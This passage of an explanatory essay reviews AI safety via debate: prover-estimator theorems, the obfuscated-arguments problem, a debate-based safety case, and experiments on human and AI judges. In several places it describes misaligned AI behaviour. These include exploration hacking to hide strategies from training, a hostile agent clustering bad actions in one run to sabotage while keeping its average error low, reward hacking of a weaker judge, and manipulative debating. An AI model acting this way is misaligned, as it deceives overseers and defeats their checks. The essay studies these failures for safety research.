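The number of judgements is now proportional to *K*², where *K* measures how much small changes in people's answers can affect the final result. That number may be fixed, but it is large. With *K* = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. Proofs like this tend to use larger constants than necessary, and a practical version would have to provide less certainty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in Lean, with somewhat different constants.

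The theorems assume that the debaters can predict human judgement accurately, and that the AI can write out an argument that people could check in full if they had the time. They also define the right answer as the one people's judgements would lead to. If people consistently misjudge a certain kind of question, the debate will reproduce their mistake. The 2023 paper leaves the problem of fallible judges open.

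### Flaws that nobody can find

Writing out every step takes a lot of work. In the programming example, the first AI would have to document in advance why every part of the code works. In *recursive* debate, the debaters expand only the disputed part, which avoids this work but creates a loophole called the *obfuscated-arguments problem*.

Suppose *x* is a 600-digit product of two large primes. A quick test shows that *x* is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that *x* is prime, splits the numbers from 2 up to the square root of *x* into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. Both debaters know that the argument has a flaw, but neither can find it. The honest debater will probably lose, because winning requires identifying the false claim. Researchers noticed arguments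 of this kind in early experiments with human debaters.

The 2025 paper's protocol, *prover-estimator debate*, no longer requires the honest side to find the flaw. One AI, the *prover*, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that smaller claim. After several rounds, the claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

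For the number *x*, the estimator can state that exactly one range contains a factor and give each of the ten claims a 90% probability. The prover can only guess. If it always states that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so on average it gains nothing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover in this protocol can secure a certain minimum reward, provided that it knows the answers to its smaller claims and that its argument is *stable*. They also prove that, for any prover, some estimator with a limited amount of extra computing power can keep the prover's average reward to roughly that minimum multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover therefore gets the most reward by answering correctly.

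Stability means that small errors in the smaller claims have only a small effect on the conclusion. If each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most *p*, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most *ρp*, for some fixed number *ρ*. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies find this. Here *ρ* is 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study means at most a 4% chance that the conclusion is wrong. In a proof with 100 steps, all of them necessary, *ρ* is 100, and a 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion wrong every time.

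The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which makes it less useful but not less safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require Lean proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

The protocol therefore solves the problem for stable arguments whose parts the AI understands. Even then, with *ρ* = 4 and five rounds of splitting, guaranteeing that the prover is right more than 95% of the time requires each of the two conditions to hold on all but about one question in 410,000. The theorem also shows only that a good estimator exists. The proof constructs it with a method that needs the right answers, so nobody can run that method, and developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds an estimator as good.

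An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of its authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026. Buhl and colleagues had based their sketch on this protocol in May 2025, before the paper was out. A safety case that relied on the earlier version would have listed an incorrect theorem as proved.

### The sketch, claim by claim

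Buhl and colleagues make four main claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to debate about as well as possible.
2. An agent that debates this well gives correct answers nearly all the time.
3. The agent's error rate stays low once it is in use.
4. The remaining errors cannot add up to serious harm.

For the second claim, they imagine a *full examination*, in which human judges consider every possible argument and counterargument. This would take far too much work, so debate is meant to reach the same answer with less. They compare debate to the board game Go, where a single game between strong players is good evidence of who had the better position, even though the game could have gone countless other ways.

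The table sets out the main supporting claims and whether each is a matter for proof, testing or judgement.

| Main claim | Supporting claim | Proposed evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI systems with realistic computing power can play the game well | Theorem about the protocol | Proved, under the theorem's conditions |
| 1 | Training has settled down | Rewards level off and outputs look reasonable | Testable |
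| 1 | Training can find the best strategy in a realistic time | Theorem about much simpler games | Judged |
| 1 | The agent did not hold back during training | No reliable method yet | Testable in principle |
| 2 | Debate gives nearly the same answers as a full examination | Theorem about the protocol | Proved, if arguments are stable |
| 2 | The arguments are stable | None yet | Judged for now |
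| 2 | A full examination would find the truth | Theoretical arguments and attempts to find faults | Judged |
| 2 | People answer the final questions well | Trial debates | Testable where answers are known, otherwise judged |
| 2 | The AI that stands in for human judges imitates them accurately | Tests of whether it is capable of deception | Testable |
| 3 | Continued training keeps the error rate low | Checks that the company set up the training correctly | Testable |
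| 4 | Experts have identified every route to serious harm | Expert analysis of threats | Judged |
| 4 | Sabotage takes at least *Z* bad actions | Expert analysis of threats | Judged |
| 4 | *Z* bad actions in one run are unlikely | Calculation from the error rate | Proved, if the estimates are right |

The agent could engage in *exploration hacking*, which means avoiding certain strategies during training so that they are never reinforced. For example, it might never use a strong counterargument that it didn't want people to learn about. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a guarantee against this a major gap. They admit that their reason for treating it as the main obstacle is "mostly a hunch".

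People could not judge all of these debates, so an AI model imitating a person would judge most of them. The theorem's oracle is then a piece of software, and someone has to show that it answers as people would.

The last row of the table depends on how the agent's errors are spread across runs, as well as on their average rate. Suppose that the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, that one action in 1,000 is bad on average, and that sabotage requires five bad actions. If errors are independent, the probability of five or more in a run is about 0.4%. But a hostile agent would not spread its errors at random. It could behave perfectly in four runs out of five and take five bad actions in the other, which also averages one per run. The probability of sabotage is then 20%. Debate training limits only the average, so 20% is the safer figure to put in the safety case.

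The company can reduce this risk by debating the finished paper several times and using it only if it passes every time. This helps less if the same flaw fools the judge in every debate.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. It is also limited to *low-stakes* settings, where a few mistakes can't do great damage, and they expect that the most dangerous future systems won't meet that condition.

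### Do debates help the judge?

The theorems assume good judges and skilled debaters, so experiments are needed to test whether real debates lead real judges to the truth. Up to 2024 the results were mixed, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Short debates about a long text did not make judges more accurate in 2022. Debate did better when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, beating *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that strong AI debaters with a hidden text also helped weaker AI judges. But the same year Kenton and colleagues found that without a hidden text, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. That result is more relevant to the research agent, whose advantage over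 the judge would be skill rather than access to a document.

In 2025 Engels and colleagues compared debate with three other games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill. In all four games, success fell as the stronger system improved.

Carro and colleagues ran the largest recent test with human judges. Their five experiments had 507 participants and covered 100 questions about little-known science and technology, such as whether supersonic airliners ever had a market. About half the participants started with a false belief. Participants gave an answer and then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words per side. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3%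 to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

Debate therefore helped, but judges who were right 58% of the time on questions with two possible answers are far less reliable than the oracle in the theorems. The percentages imply only about 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the other, so the gap between the two final scores could be due to chance. The improvement within the debate group is firmer evidence that debate helped. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, but letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

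AI judges benefited less reliably. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance. This is a problem for the safety case, which relies on an AI judge. A more cooperative format may suit weak judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step. This format beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest AI judge but did slightly worse than debate for two stronger ones.

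People can also fall for rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as jargon, padding or logical fallacies. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulative side. The study used only manipulations that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so ordinary debates may be less misleading.

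Liu and colleagues also report that participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That comparison is weak because there were only four stories, and each had a fixed speaking order. The two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

All these experiments used debaters that had not been trained to debate, but the safety case depends on training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, its marks rose while the share of correct answers eventually fell, because the model was learning to get high marks for wrong solutions. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic,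 compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained with the correct answers.

This is the best evidence so far that debate training can work, but Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of the critiques. In early trials without a limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Researchers can also measure such failures in mathematics because there are answers to check against, but in open-ended research they might not notice that the judge was being fooled.

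### Objections to safety cases

People who write a safety case usually want the system approved, which makes confirmation bias likely. They may look for evidence that supports each claim and stop when they find it. Safety cases can partly address this by including *defeaters*, which are reasons why a piece of evidence might fail. Buhl and colleagues list many, such as a debater using a word in different senses in two smaller claims so that an invalid argument looks valid. But writers can list only the doubts that occur to them, so it would help to have a separate team at the company write the case against its system.

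Another objection is that the 0.4% in the sabotage example is falsely precise. It assumes that errors are independent and relies on a guess that sabotage takes five bad actions. People supply that guess, as they do *d* in the bound *e* + *d*, and a better theorem would not improve it. Still, a safety case at least states the guess where others can challenge it. Writers can also give ranges and admit what is missing, as Buhl and colleagues do by leaving two evidence boxes blank, but a reader who skips to the final number will still be misled.

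*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted little of the practice behind it. Engineers in established industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while cases about AI alignment tend to justify a finished system at release. This is a strong criticism of a document that a company writes just before a launch, but it applies less to the debate sketch, which Buhl and colleagues wrote long before any such system existed, partly to work out what research it would need. Lee and colleagues propose software that updates a case after every design change and round of tests, which would answer part of the objection.

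### Who would review the case

Lee and colleagues would have government bodies or accredited outside firms review each safety case. The reviewers would check that the case is complete and consistent, that the evidence is authentic, and that the safety measures still work over time. A registry would store approved versions so that oversight bodies could compare systems and trace changes.

No single reviewer could assess the whole debate case. Mathematicians would have to read the theorem and its definitions, since the paper's own authors at first missed the fault in their definition of stability. Engineers would need access to the training records. Estimating how many bad actions sabotage takes requires people who know how AI research can go wrong, and two such experts could reasonably disagree. Buhl and colleagues also suggest regular external verification that the company follows its own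 procedure, such as resetting the datacentre after each run, and an auditor could do this ordinary inspection without a view on the theorem.

Buhl and colleagues note that Google DeepMind has committed to safety cases for future systems that reach certain capability levels, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to similar documents.

Outside auditors are also on the way. In December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire them, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The dates are:

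| What each company promised | By |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff that watches over the safety of its models | End of 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | End of 2026 |
| Minimum standards inside the company for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a goal, not a firm promise) | End of January 2027 |

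The agreement behind these dates is nonbinding, according to the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). None of the five commitments mentions a safety case or requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They may also start a month before the companies have minimum standards for them to check.
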